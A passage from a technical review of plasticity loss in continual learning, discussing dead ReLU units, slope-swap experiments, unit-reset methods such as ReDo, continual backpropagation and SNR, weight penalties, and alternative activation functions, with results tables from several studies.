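The network with batch normalization is the clearest case of plasticity loss without dead units in the last hidden layer. Batch normalization subtracts a unit's average preactivation over the batch, divides by the standard deviation, and adds a learned shift. When Nakatsuka and Kubo fixed the shift at zero, the layer still had no dead units, but the gap grew from 11.0 to 12.9 points. On Permuted MNIST, the same change reduced the share of dead units in the last hidden layer from 16.5% to 0% but increased the gap from 9.3 to 12.2 points.

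In a network with layer normalization trained on Permuted MNIST, centring the inputs and fixing the biases and shifts at zero reduced the dead fraction of that layer from 26.5% to 0%. The gap hardly changed, going from 10.5 to 10.7 points. Dead units therefore can't have caused much of the gap in that network, unless these changes also did enough harm to cancel out the benefit of removing them.

Some loss of learning ability can also remain after resets revive nearly all dead units. In a fully connected network learning real CIFAR-100 classes, ReDo lowered the dead fraction from 33.6% to 0.2% and raised late accuracy from 43.2% to 53.4%, but a network with units that can't die reached 66.4%. Reviving units can also leave too many of them active on most inputs. On Continual ImageNet, Robine and colleagues found that ReDo removed most silent units but left many active on 75–95% of inputs.

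Dead units also can't explain the loss of learning ability in Lewandowski and colleagues' leaky ReLU network, which didn't show the expected rise in dormancy either. However, they measured dormancy by using entropy to calculate how unevenly a layer's total output was spread over its units, not by counting inactive units. A layer's output could become more uneven without any unit becoming inactive.

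Whether a network counts as having lost plasticity also depends on the measure. Lewandowski and colleagues showed that the average error during a task can rise from one task to the next even when the final error stays constant. Some of the losses that Nakatsuka and Kubo measured with online accuracy may therefore reflect slower learning early in a task rather than a worse final result.

### Swapping only the slopes

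Networks with different numbers of dead units usually also have different weights, so comparing them can't show whether the dead units cause a difference in learning ability. Nakatsuka and Kubo therefore devised an intervention that changes the activation derivatives but initially leaves everything else the same.

To restore a degraded network's early slopes, they saved it at the end of task 10 and again at the end of task 490. They ran each image of the next task through both versions. For a given unit and image, let z₀ be the preactivation in the later version and z₁ the preactivation in the earlier one, with d = z₁ − z₀. They then continued training the later version, but replaced the unit's output with

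φ(z₀) + φ(z + d) − φ(z₀ + d)

z is the unit's current preactivation, which changes during training, while z₀ and d stay fixed for each image. At the start, z equals z₀, so the last two terms cancel and the output is φ(z₀), as before. But the slope with respect to z is now φ′(z₁), the slope from the earlier version.

Suppose a ReLU's preactivation on some image was 1 in the earlier version and −3 in the later one, so d is 4. The table shows what happens as training changes z.

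| Current preactivation z | Ordinary ReLU: output | Ordinary ReLU: slope | After the swap: output | After the swap: slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −3.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

Both units output zero at first, so the network has the same weights, predictions and loss with either one. But only the unit with the restored slope can learn from this image. In the reverse case, an active unit in the early network is given a slope of zero. It keeps its present output but can't adjust it unless its preactivation rises far enough.

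The table shows how the swaps changed online accuracy on the next task, in percentage points.

| Tasks and layers swapped | Early slopes given to degraded network | Degraded slopes given to early network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continual ImageNet, all four hidden layers | +15.7 | −21.2 |
| Permuted MNIST, second hidden layer | −3.4 | −12.5 |
| Real CIFAR-100 classes, second hidden layer | +21.3 | −6.0 |

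On Continual ImageNet and the real CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy changed in the expected direction for all ten seeds. Since the networks started the task with identical weights and predictions, this is strong evidence that losing slope makes learning harder. On Continual ImageNet, restoring the slopes recovered about 55% of the accuracy the network had lost since early in the sequence.

On Permuted MNIST, removing the slope hurt every network, but restoring it helped only one of the ten on the next task. On the task after that, restoring it raised accuracy by 3.0 points and helped nine. One possible reason for the delay is that the degraded network kept Adam's old running averages. These are close to zero for units that have received no gradient, so the first steps after the slope was restored may have been too large. But the same should have happened on Continual ImageNet, where restoring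 the slope helped immediately.

Restoring slopes makes gradients larger, so it might act like a higher learning rate. Nakatsuka and Kubo tested this in three other settings, including the real CIFAR-100 classes. They adjusted the degraded network's learning rate to match either the gradients or the update sizes of the restored network, and accuracy was at least 13 points lower than with restored slopes. They tested only constant adjustments for each layer, but these results make a simple learning-rate effect unlikely.

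Once training begins, the swap changes more than the slope. As the example shows, a ReLU can then output negative values, and each unit combines its old response with a new, trainable correction. The early network also makes the slopes vary across images. Some of the benefit may come from this flexibility and the variety of slopes.

The swap also helps explain the weight cap's effect on ELUs. In networks that learned random MNIST labels, giving an uncapped network the slopes of a capped one raised accuracy from 16.9% to 84.6%. The reverse swap lowered the capped network's accuracy from 80.8% to 19.7%. In this setting, the cap probably helped largely by preserving the slopes.

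### Lost slope without dead units

A dead ReLU has a slope of zero on every image, but a live one can have a slope of zero on nearly every image. Consider two layers of 100 units:

| Layer | Dead units | Average slope over units and images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 units active on 1% of images | 0% | 0.01 |
| 50 units active on half of the images, 50 dead | 50% | 0.25 |

The layer without dead units has far less slope, a difference that a count of dead units misses. The swap changes the slopes of both live and dead units, so it shows that lost slope harms learning, but not how much of the harm comes from completely dead units. The effects of lost slope and dead units are hard to separate in the degraded Continual ImageNet networks because most had no live units in their last hidden layer.

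Average slope doesn't explain every loss of plasticity either. In the batch-normalized network on Continual ImageNet, fixing the shift at zero raised the average slope in the last hidden layer from 0.30 to 0.54, yet the network lost more plasticity.

### How many live units a task needs

The same dead fraction leaves far fewer live units in a narrow layer than in a wide one. Nakatsuka and Kubo's capped network had about nine live units in its first layer and 81 in its second, and it learned permuted digits better than a fresh network did. Dohare and colleagues' networks had about 1,500 live units per layer on average, yet their accuracy on permuted digits had declined. That was probably enough live units for this task. But their networks saw six times as many images per task as Nakatsuka and Kubo's did, and the last few points of accuracy may require many more units than basic digit recognition.

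The number of live units a network needs also depends on the task. To tell two classes apart, the output layer needs only one live unit below it, provided that unit responds more strongly to one class than to the other. To memorize random labels for 1,200 images, the network must make many more distinctions. A fraction of dead units that does no harm on Continual ImageNet could therefore impair learning on random-label tasks.

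### Separating missing units from other damage

One could measure how dead units affect learning by giving a fresh network the same number of live units as a trained one. At a task switch, the experimenters would count the dead units in each layer of the trained network on the new images, then disable the same number in each layer of a fresh network. They would train both networks on the new task, along with a fresh network with no disabled units.

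Suppose the complete fresh network reached 83% accuracy, the fresh network with disabled units 78%, and the trained network 60%. Missing units would then account for 5 points of the 23-point gap, and the other 18 would come from differences in the remaining weights or in the optimizer's running averages. To keep revived units from affecting the result, the experimenters could train another copy of the trained network with its dead units deleted.

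A second experiment could restore slopes only in dead units, only in live units, or in both. If restoring slopes in the dead units produced most of the benefit, a count of dead units would capture most of the damage from lost slope. If restoring slopes in the live units helped as much, the count would miss a large part of that damage. The experimenters would need to run these tests before any layer died completely, because such a layer has no live units.

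## What resetting inactive units achieves

Resetting dead units is a remedy, and it also tests whether losing them was limiting the network's ability to learn. A dead unit contributes nothing to the network's predictions, so replacing it with a fresh one mainly changes what the network can learn next. If learning improves, the loss of that unit was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, the network may not have needed the unit, other damage may be limiting learning, or the fresh unit may have died before it became useful. Most reset methods also replace units that are still active, so their successes are weaker evidence about dead units.

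### Replacing a unit without changing the predictions

ReDo, the method that Sokar and colleagues proposed for dormant units, runs alongside ordinary training. It repeats three operations every F gradient steps:

1. Run a batch of inputs through the network and compute every unit's dormancy score.
2. Give each unit with a score at or below τ new incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as the original ones.
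3. Set the outgoing weights of those units to zero.

In the Atari experiments, F was 1,000 and the batch had 64 inputs.

If τ is 0, the reset leaves the network's output on the batch unchanged. A dead unit contributes nothing to the next layer because its output is zero. After the reset, the unit is active on some inputs but still contributes nothing, because its outgoing weight is zero. This holds only for inputs on which the unit was silent. A unit that fires on one input in a hundred has a 53% chance of being silent on a whole batch of 64, and resetting it changes the predictions on the inputs that activate it. With τ above zero, the output can change on the batch too. For example, if a unit always outputs 0.02 and has an outgoing weight of 5, resetting it removes a contribution of 0.1 to the next layer.

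The reset unit's outgoing weights start at 0 and change before its incoming weights do. Suppose the unit outputs 0.8 on an example and the derivative of the loss with respect to the next unit's preactivation is −0.5. With plain SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, the outgoing weight moves from 0 to 0.04. The incoming weights' gradient has the outgoing weight as a factor, so they get no gradient in the first step but do in the next. When Sokar and colleagues drew the outgoing weights at random instead, agents scored lower on five Atari games because the random weights disturbed the network's predictions.

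### What to do with Adam's running averages

For a unit that is dormant but not dead, Adam's running average of the gradient is usually nonzero. If a reset replaces the unit's weights but keeps this average, the next few updates push the new weights in a direction computed for the old ones.

For a unit that has been dead for thousands of steps, the averages of the gradient and its square are both close to zero. When the unit receives a gradient again, its first updates are therefore too large, as they are after a task switch. Setting both averages to zero doesn't prevent this, because they were already near zero.

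Adam avoids the same problem at the start of training by dividing the average gradient by 1 − 0.9ᵏ and the average square by 1 − 0.999ᵏ, where k is the number of steps so far. With a constant gradient, every step is then the size of the learning rate. But implementations usually keep one count for a whole group of weights, so weights reset after thousands of steps get almost no correction. A clean reset therefore has to set both averages to zero and restart the count for the reset weights alone. ReDo's published algorithm lists only the changes to the weights. The DQN agents in the paper used an ε of 0.00015, and this value, far above the usual default, limits the steps when gradients are small.

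### ReDo in Atari games

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN agents on 17 Atari games for 10 million frames, with five runs per game, at replay ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. Ordinary agents collapsed at the higher ratios, while agents with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. Results were similar with a larger residual network, with targets that used three steps of reward instead of one, and with an agent designed to learn from little play. With the same number of gradient updates, ReDo agents at a ratio of 1 scored about as well after 2.5 million frames as those at a ratio of 0.25 after 10 million.

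ReDo lowers dormancy without changing the replay ratio, and scores recover. This makes it more likely that dormancy, and not just the extra training, caused some of the harm at high ratios. But the agents did best with τ at 0.1, so some of the units ReDo reset still had some output. ReDo also prevented the drop in scores in networks with leaky ReLUs, where units always pass some gradient, so reviving dead units can't be its only benefit.

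At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo outperformed weight decay and periodic resets of one of the last layers, which performed about as well as each other. The comparison used the best of four settings for weight decay, the best of four for layer resets, and the best of nine combinations of interval and threshold for ReDo.

ReDo didn't improve the scores of agents that controlled four simulated robots, though weight decay and full-network resets lowered them in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suspected that these networks had more units than the tasks required, so they narrowed the networks for one of the robots, an ant. ReDo then raised the average return from 3,964 to 4,472 at half the usual width, and from 2,016 to 2,115 at a quarter of it. Both differences are small compared with the spread between runs, so they only weakly support the idea that dormant units matter when live ones are scarce.

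One control experiment tested whether it matters which units are reset. Every 1,000 steps, the experimenters reset a scheduled share of the units, starting at 10% and falling gradually to zero. They chose the units with the lowest scores, the units with the highest scores, or random ones. Performance collapsed when they reset the highest-scoring or random units, so the effect of fresh random weights depends on which units receive them. But the collapse mostly shows that agents need their active units. The comparison with untreated agents is the relevant one for judging whether dormant units do harm.

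### Continual backpropagation

Where ReDo resets all the units below a threshold, continual backpropagation replaces a small, steady number of the least useful units, whether or not any are dead. Dohare and colleagues calculate a unit's utility as a running average of

|h − h̄| × (|v₁| + |v₂| + …) / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where h is the unit's output, h̄ is the running average of that output, and v and w are its outgoing and incoming weights. The table shows what this formula rewards, with averages in place of single values.

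| Unit | Variation in output | Sum of outgoing weights | Sum of incoming weights | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Always outputs 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Varied output, small weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Varied output, large weights | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |

A unit with a constant output has no utility because biases in the next layer can supply the same constant. When the algorithm replaces a unit, it adds the unit's average contribution to those biases. Large incoming weights lower a unit's utility because Adam's steps are limited in size and so change large weights by a smaller proportion.

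The replacement rate ρ is the share of eligible units in each layer that the algorithm replaces per step. At a rate of 0.0001, the algorithm replaces one unit every five steps in a layer with 2,000 eligible units. Over a Permuted MNIST task of 60,000 examples, it would make 12,000 replacements in each layer, six times the layer's number of units.

A newly reset unit has outgoing weights of zero and therefore a utility of zero, so without protection it would be replaced next. The algorithm makes units eligible for replacement only after a set number of steps, such as 100. If it replaces one unit per layer every five steps, about 20 units in each layer are protected at any time.

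In the Permuted MNIST experiment, continual backpropagation was the only method whose accuracy didn't decline over 800 tasks, and this held for a wide range of replacement rates. The network had almost no dead units, its weights stopped growing, and its effective rank stayed higher than under ordinary training. On Continual ImageNet, continual backpropagation did better on the 5,000th task than on the first, and it outperformed L2 regularization and Shrink and Perturb.

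The results over very long sequences are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of dead units. The formula favors replacing units with large incoming weights, so the method limits weight growth by design. It also replaces units with constant outputs, which may raise the effective rank. Any of these changes could have preserved plasticity.

### How long a silence is too long

Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, propose SNR, a method that resets a unit when it has been silent for unusually long given its own firing history. After 20 silent examples, a unit that normally fires on half of all inputs is probably dead, but one that normally fires on 1% of them probably isn't. If a unit fires with probability p on each example, the chance that it stays silent for n examples in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. SNR estimates p from the average time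 between the unit's recent firings, and resets the unit when the chance of a silence as long as the current one falls to a threshold η or below.

With η = 0.01, the waiting times differ greatly:

| Usual firing rate | Silent examples before SNR resets the unit | Chance that a live unit is silent for 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7 | almost zero |
| 10% | 44 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 459 | 37% |

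A rule that resets every unit after 100 examples without firing would wait longer than necessary for the first unit and often reset the third by mistake. SNR also resets some healthy units by mistake. The 1% chance of a mistaken reset applies to each gap between firings, so a healthy unit would last only about 100 firings on average, and long training therefore needs a smaller η.

Farias and Jozefiak derive the rule from a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the unit still fires with probability p, and the alternative is that it never fires. The best test minimizes the probabilities of the two possible errors plus a penalty λ for each example it waits. One firing proves that the unit is alive, so the only question is when to give up. Suppose the unit has been silent for s examples, which happens to a live unit with probability q = (1 − p)ˢ. Waiting for one more example lowers the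 chance of wrongly declaring a live unit dead by qp. It adds λ(q + 1) to the penalty, since both a silent live unit and a dead one would keep the test waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

qp > λ(q + 1), or equivalently q > λ/(p − λ)

If the penalty is proportional to the firing rate, λ = αp, the cutoff is α/(1 − α) for every unit, and this is SNR's single threshold η. This result assumes that the penalty is proportional and that a unit either keeps its old firing rate or is dead. The second assumption can fail after a task switch, because a healthy unit may fire less often on the new data.

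They also show that, under these assumptions, a single fixed waiting time can do much worse than SNR. When some units fire on 1% of inputs and others on 50%, and α is 0.01, their formula gives the fixed rule roughly ten times as many errors as SNR, up to a constant factor. The fixed rule is a simplified stand-in for ReDo, which also takes the size of a unit's output into account.

### A single ReLU on the wrong side

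Farias and Jozefiak also give a theoretical case in which resets succeed and L2 regularization fails. A single ReLU is trained to match a target ReLU on inputs made up of d independent, normally distributed numbers. An adversary chooses the target after seeing the unit's starting weights. This choice represents a switch to the task for which the old weights are least suitable.

A ReLU unit with one input x starts with weight 1 and bias 0, so it is active when x is positive. The target it is trained to match has weight −1 and bias −0.5, so the target is active when x is below −0.5. The correct output is zero wherever the unit is active, so every gradient update lowers its output. The unit gets no gradient from inputs on which the target is active, because it is inactive there. Training therefore pushes it toward inactivity without the unit learning anything about the target. An L2 penalty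 doesn't help, because it also pulls the weights toward zero.

Their first theorem extends this to any number of inputs, d. If the unit's starting bias is zero or negative, and the target has exactly opposite weights and a low enough bias, the unit's average loss always stays above that of a unit that outputs zero. The theorem requires a learning rate below 1/(2(d + 1)) and a penalty strength below 2d.

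The second theorem adds resets, which give the unit new weights in a random direction whenever its average output is at or below a small number δ. The printed algorithm reverses this condition, so it resets active units instead. Some random directions put the weights on the right side, and from there gradient descent can find the target. With resets, the expected average loss over T steps is at most proportional to d² ln T / T, which tends to zero as T grows.

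This result has demanding assumptions:

- Gradients and average outputs are exact, as if computed from infinitely many inputs.
- The target never changes after the adversary has chosen it.
- The target's weight vector is 2π times as long as the fresh ones, and its bias is not below about −0.2 times that length.

The first theorem covers only regularization that pulls weights toward zero. A network also has many units, and another one may already be active on the inputs that matter. Still, a reset can succeed where shrinking the weights can't, because drawing new random weights can reverse a unit's direction.

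### Growing networks and changing single weights

One can hold some capacity back and add it during training instead of replacing units. In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) start with about 20% of the full network. At intervals, they compute the gradient that each missing connection would receive and add the connections with the largest gradients. They also prune fully dormant units, up to a limit set by the number of new connections, and the pruned connections can return later.

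One study compared networks that grew during training with fixed networks of the same final size, in agents that learned to make a simulated cheetah run. Even adding connections at random improved scores and kept more units active. Choosing the new connections by gradient helped further, and so did pruning. Results varied a lot between runs later in training, so the study added a procedure that revisits older experience.

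They suggest that new connections send gradient to units close to going dormant. But a network that starts at 20% of its full size is also sparse for much of its training, and Ma and colleagues' agents improved when their networks were simply sparse from the start.

Changing a few weights can revive a unit without replacing it, as Whitaker and Whitley showed, though accuracy on a single task hardly changed.

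In multi-agent learning, how units are chosen for resetting has mattered as much as the reset. In StarCraft experiments by Liu, Gao and colleagues, ReDo helped teams of agents only when it chose units by relative gradient instead of output.

### Resets against weight penalties

Farias and Jozefiak compared SNR with other methods on four sequences of image tasks. They tuned each method on five random seeds and tested it on five others. The table shows average accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks for networks trained with Adam. L2 Init is a penalty that pulls weights toward their initial values instead of toward zero.

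| Method | Permuted MNIST | Random-label MNIST | Random-label CIFAR-10 | Continual ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 11% | 15% | 58% |
| SNR | 88% | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88% | 95% | 33% | 82% |
| ReDo | 85% | 67% | 74% | 80% |
| L2 regularization | 88% | 95% | 97% | 80% |
| L2 Init | 88% | 96% | 98% | 83% |

SNR was best or tied for best everywhere, but its lead over L2 Init was at most 2 points, except with plain SGD, where it was 2 to 6 points. On random-label CIFAR-10, continual backpropagation reached only 33%, while SNR reached 98% with the same optimizer, so the way a method chooses units, or how often it replaces them, can decide the outcome. One reset method's failure therefore doesn't show that resets can't help on these tasks, or rule out dead units as a cause of the problem.

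The most careful comparison so far suggests that resets are not the best remedy. Nakatsuka and Kubo tuned seven existing methods the same way, trying each with four learning rates and, where it had adjustable settings, several strengths. For each method, they chose the combination with the highest online accuracy on three seeds, then ran it on ten other seeds for 500 tasks. Concat ReLU, one of the seven, passes on both the positive and negative parts of each preactivation. The table gives the average online accuracy over all tasks and the gap to scratch in points, where a negative gap means that the network did better than a fresh one.

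| Method | Continual ImageNet: accuracy | Gap | Permuted MNIST: accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | −4.1 | 78.8% | +8.1 |
| L2 Init | 89.3% | −7.6 | 88.4% | −4.6 |
| L2 regularization | 87.2% | −6.9 | 87.7% | −4.3 |
| ReDo | 86.1% | −4.4 | 87.8% | −3.7 |
| Continual backpropagation | 85.4% | −3.9 | 87.4% | −3.6 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 83.1% | −2.5 | 86.5% | −2.7 |
| Concat ReLU | 88.4% | −5.3 | 85.0% | +0.3 |
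| Layer normalization | 68.5% | +17.1 | 80.5% | +10.5 |

Both reset methods prevented the loss of plasticity on both sequences, but L2 Init did better on every measure. Ordinary L2 regularization did better than both reset methods on Continual ImageNet and was about as accurate as ReDo on Permuted MNIST. The paper includes no direct test of resets against the penalties, but the 95% intervals for the gaps of ReDo and L2 Init don't overlap on either sequence. ReDo's best setting used the shortest interval tried, one reset per task, so more frequent resets might have worked a little better.

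Farias and Jozefiak argue that penalties are also harder to tune. In their experiments, making L2 Init, Shrink and Perturb or continual backpropagation ten times stronger than the best setting could lower performance by at least 72 points. Varying SNR's threshold usually lowered performance by at most 2 points, but this was a gentler test because they stayed within the range of values that had been best in some experiment. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's tuning runs on Continual ImageNet, a tenfold change in either direction lowered performance by 3 to 5 points for L2 Init and about 2 points for continual backpropagation.

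### Dead units that remain

In the same comparison, the networks with L2 regularization kept their plasticity despite many dead units, as the network with capped weights did. After 500 tasks of Permuted MNIST, 41.4% of the units in the first hidden layer and 32.1% in the second were dead in Nakatsuka and Kubo's network with L2 regularization, compared with 3.8% and 0.0% with continual backpropagation. Yet the network with L2 regularization ended up slightly further ahead of a fresh network than the one with continual backpropagation did. On Continual ImageNet, 30.7% of the last hidden layer was dead with L2 regularization and 1.0% with continual backpropagation, but the lead over a fresh network was 3 points larger with L2 regularization.

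The tuning runs also test the effect of dead units more directly than any of the finished methods do. At a learning rate of 0.001 on Continual ImageNet, the unmodified network averaged 64.3% accuracy over three seeds. ReDo with τ = 0, which resets only dead units, raised this to 81.3%. Raising τ to 0.025, so that ReDo also reset weakly active units, brought it to 86.2%, and the best L2 Init setting reached 89.4%. Resetting dead units alone gave about two thirds of the improvement that L2 Init achieved.

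These resets leave live units and current predictions almost unchanged, so the gain from them is good evidence that dead units were harming this network. The case is extreme, though, because without resets the last hidden layer often died completely. A few fresh units in such a layer are enough to let gradient through again, so a network with half its units alive might gain far less.

### Damage that unit resets don't reach

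Resets alone have done poorly in transformers. Farias and Jozefiak trained a small language model on text from Shakespeare's *The Tempest* and shuffled the vocabulary for each of 500 tasks, so that every token stood for a different one. The model had 256 ReLU units and an attention layer, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The table shows the loss at the end of each task, averaged over the last 50 tasks.

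| Method | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.01 |
| SNR | 3.02 |
| Continual backpropagation | 2.94 |
| ReDo | 2.81 |
| L2 on all weights | 0.31 |
| L2 on all weights, with SNR | 0.26 |
| L2 on attention weights only | 0.11 |
| L2 on attention weights only, with SNR | 0.09 |

Without a penalty, the attention weights kept growing and attention narrowed to very few tokens. Resetting ReLU units doesn't change those weights, so the failure of resets here shows that dead units weren't the main obstacle to learning, but gives little evidence about whether they are harmful.

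A vision transformer on Continual ImageNet gave similar results. Training accuracy over the last 50 tasks was 64.3% without treatment, 65.5% with SNR and 92.0% with L2 Init. SNR combined with a penalty on the attention weights reached 93.4%.

In another version of the Shakespeare experiment, all the models had L2 regularization to limit weight growth, and resets helped more when more units were inactive. At the original model size, only 0.06% of units were inactive at a typical moment, and adding SNR lowered the average loss over all tasks from 0.159 to 0.154, well within the variation between runs. In a model with 16 times as many weights, trained on more text per task, 32.9% of units were inactive. SNR reduced that to almost none and lowered the loss from 0.377 to 0.324.

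## What happens when units cannot die or are kept active

If networks stop learning because their units have zero slope, a network whose units always have some slope should keep learning. Experimenters can replace the ReLU with a function that has no flat side, or keep the preactivations in a range where the ReLU isn't flat. Both approaches preserve plasticity on some task sequences, but on others they prevent only part of the loss of plasticity, or none of it.

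### Activation functions without a flat side

A leaky ReLU outputs z when the preactivation z is positive and az when it is negative, where a is a fixed slope such as 0.01. An ELU outputs eᶻ − 1 for negative z, so its slope there is eᶻ. GELU, a smooth function common in language models, outputs z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A concatenated ReLU passes on two outputs, max(0, z) and max(0, −z). If z is positive, the first output is z and the second is 0. If z is negative, the first is 0 and the second is −z, which is positive. One of the pair is therefore active for any nonzero preactivation. If the outgoing weights of the two outputs are v⁺ and v⁻, the pair contributes

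v⁺ × max(0, z) + v⁻ × max(0, −z)

to a unit in the next layer. The slope of this contribution is v⁺ for positive z and −v⁻ for negative z. A leaky ReLU is the special case in which v⁻ = −a × v⁺, so a concatenated ReLU in effect learns its own negative slope for every outgoing connection.

Nakatsuka and Kubo introduced a function called kunekune in 2026. It is a straight line of slope 1 at both ends, with a curved stretch in between:

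- z, if 2αz is below −2π
- z + sin²(αz)/α, if 2αz is between −2π and π
- z + 1/α, if 2αz is above π

The slope of the middle part is 1 + sin(2αz), where α is 0.6 divided by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the unit's preactivation, within fixed limits. The curved part therefore widens as preactivations spread out. The table compares slopes, with α set to 0.6 for kunekune.

| Function | Slope at z = 1 | Slope at z = −1 | Slope at z = −10 |
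| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, a = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ELU | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| GELU | 1.08 | −0.08 | about −10⁻²¹ |
| Kunekune | 1.93 | 0.07 | 1 |

An ELU's slope never reaches zero, but by Nakatsuka and Kubo's threshold of 10⁻⁶, the unit still counts as dead if all its preactivations are below about −14. A GELU falls below the threshold at much less negative preactivations. Kunekune's slope is zero at a single point, near z = −1.3 in this case, but a unit would lose its gradient only if its preactivation had that value on every input.

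### Concatenated ReLUs in Atari games

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on five Atari games in a repeating cycle. The agent played each game for 20 million frames, then moved to the next with its weights and stored experience intact. In most games it learned more slowly on each return and eventually stopped improving.

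When an agent cycling through games returned to Alien for the tenth time, its network's weights changed only 20% as much as they had during the first visit. In an agent that played only Alien for as long, the figure was 75%. The cycling agent's errors stayed large while its gradients shrank almost to zero, and only a tiny fraction of the units in its fully connected hidden layers was active.

With concatenated ReLUs, the agent matched or improved on its earlier performance in all five games. Doubling the outputs also changes the number of parameters, so Abbas and colleagues tested one version with about twice as many and another with about half as many. Both kept learning. When agents learned a single game from scratch, concatenated and ordinary ReLUs performed about equally well, so concatenated ReLUs aren't simply better at Atari.

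Abbas and colleagues' results with concatenated ReLUs are some of the best evidence that preventing inactivity preserves plasticity in reinforcement learning, though they come from only five runs per condition. For comparison at each later visit to a game, they reused the scores from the first visit instead of training fresh agents. About half of the outputs stayed active, but the definition of a concatenated ReLU guarantees that. The agent still forgot each game between visits and had to learn it again.

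The pair of outputs from a concatenated ReLU can become linear if its preactivation never changes sign, because one output is then dead on every input while the other passes all the gradient. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's tuned comparison, concatenated ReLUs preserved plasticity on Continual ImageNet but at best matched fresh networks on Permuted MNIST.

### How much slope is enough

Results for leaky ReLUs are less consistent. Sokar and colleagues found that using them in DQN agents reduced dormancy only mildly. But a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs can count as dormant while still passing 1% of the gradient.

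Whether a negative slope of 1% is enough depends on the task. Nakatsuka and Kubo varied the slope in fully connected networks that learned random labels for CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the median online accuracy over tasks 31 to 50, both for pixels scaled between 0 and 1 and for standardized pixels.

| Negative slope | Raw pixels | Standardized pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ReLU) | 11.3% | 11.3% |
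| 0.01 | 38.8% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 96.6% |
| 0.3 | 84.5% | 97.9% |

Larger slopes gave higher accuracy, so the size of the gradient matters, not only whether it is nonzero. Networks with ELU, GELU or SiLU (also known as Swish) scored between 10% and 13%, close to chance, although none of these functions has a completely flat section.

Dohare and colleagues saw a loss of plasticity with all six activation functions they tried (sigmoid, tanh, ELU, leaky ReLU, ReLU and Swish) on a slowly changing regression problem. A network with five hidden units had to match the output of a fixed network with 100. The input was 21 bits and a constant. Six bits were random on every example, and one of the other 15 flipped every 10,000 examples. Over 3 million examples, the error first fell and then rose with every activation function. ReLU and tanh networks ended up about as bad as a linear model, while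 ELU networks lost less plasticity.

The leaky ReLU result shows that plasticity can decline without dead units, even when the inputs change gradually. But the network's five units can't represent the target, so it has to keep revising an approximation that fits only recent inputs. A network with spare units might lose less plasticity.

Lute Lillo and Nick Cheney looked for the best slope for negative inputs in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100, either on all the classes together or on groups of classes in turn. When the network trained on all classes together, every function except tanh and sigmoid reached an accuracy between 71% and 74%. When it trained on groups in turn, accuracies ranged from 20.9% for GELU to 33.0% for a leaky ReLU whose slope varied randomly during training, and ReLU reached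 24.4%.

The best fixed slopes were between 0.6 and 0.9. As the slope approached zero, about 45% of the units became inactive under a criterion that also counts units with very small outputs. As it approached 1, few units were inactive, but the loss became sharply curved and accuracy fell. A slope of exactly 1 would make the network linear. Letting each unit learn its own slope didn't solve the problem, because the slopes drifted to between 0.3 and 0.6. Accuracy reached only 30.1%.

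These accuracies probably depend on forgetting as well as plasticity, since a network that learns classes in groups has to remember the earlier ones. The best slope also varies between networks. With real CIFAR-100 classes, Nakatsuka and Kubo's fully connected network was most accurate at a slope of 0.3, reaching 63.2%, and fell to 58.8% at 0.7. For their convolutional network, they chose a slope of 0.8 by tuning, which was at the edge of the range they tried.

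Lillo and Cheney also tested how networks recover from a shock. During one of every ten passes through the data, they multiplied all preactivations by a factor between 0.25 and 2. They called a unit saturated if its slope was below 0.001. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units failed to recover in about half of runs, compared with about 13% for the leaky ReLU family. This definition favours leaky ReLUs, because a unit with a fixed slope of 0.6 can never count as saturated.

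They then designed Smooth-Leaky, a leaky ReLU with a rounded bend:

f(z) = az + (1 − a) × z × σ(cz/p)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and c and p set the width of the bend. On Nakatsuka and Kubo's random-label tasks, Smooth-Leaky did about as well as an ordinary leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) compared a version that has random slopes with other activation functions on seven datasets, with the learning rate tuned separately for each function, and found that its advantage depended on the setting.

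*Sustaining Plasticity via Learnable Wavelet Activations in Continual Learning* (2026) builds each activation function from a broad curve plus learnable local ripples (wavelets), and reports better results than existing methods. It also warns that learnable activation functions can cause forgetting, because training on a new task may reshape a function the network needs for older tasks.

### Tests of kunekune

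Kunekune comes closer to testing the whole idea, because its slope stays near 1 however far the preactivations drift. The table compares late accuracy in three of Nakatsuka and Kubo's experiments. The first uses random labels with standardized pixels, and the other two use real CIFAR-100 classes.

| Function | Random labels, fully connected | Real classes, fully connected | Real classes, convolutional |
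| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 11.3% | 42.4% | 48.4% |
| Leaky ReLU | 97.9% (slope 0.3) | 63.2% (slope 0.3) | 78.4% (slope 0.8) |
| ELU | 10.1% | 64.9% | 84.0% |
| GELU | 11.3% | 59.6% | not tested |
| Kunekune | 98.7% | 66.7% | 78.9% |

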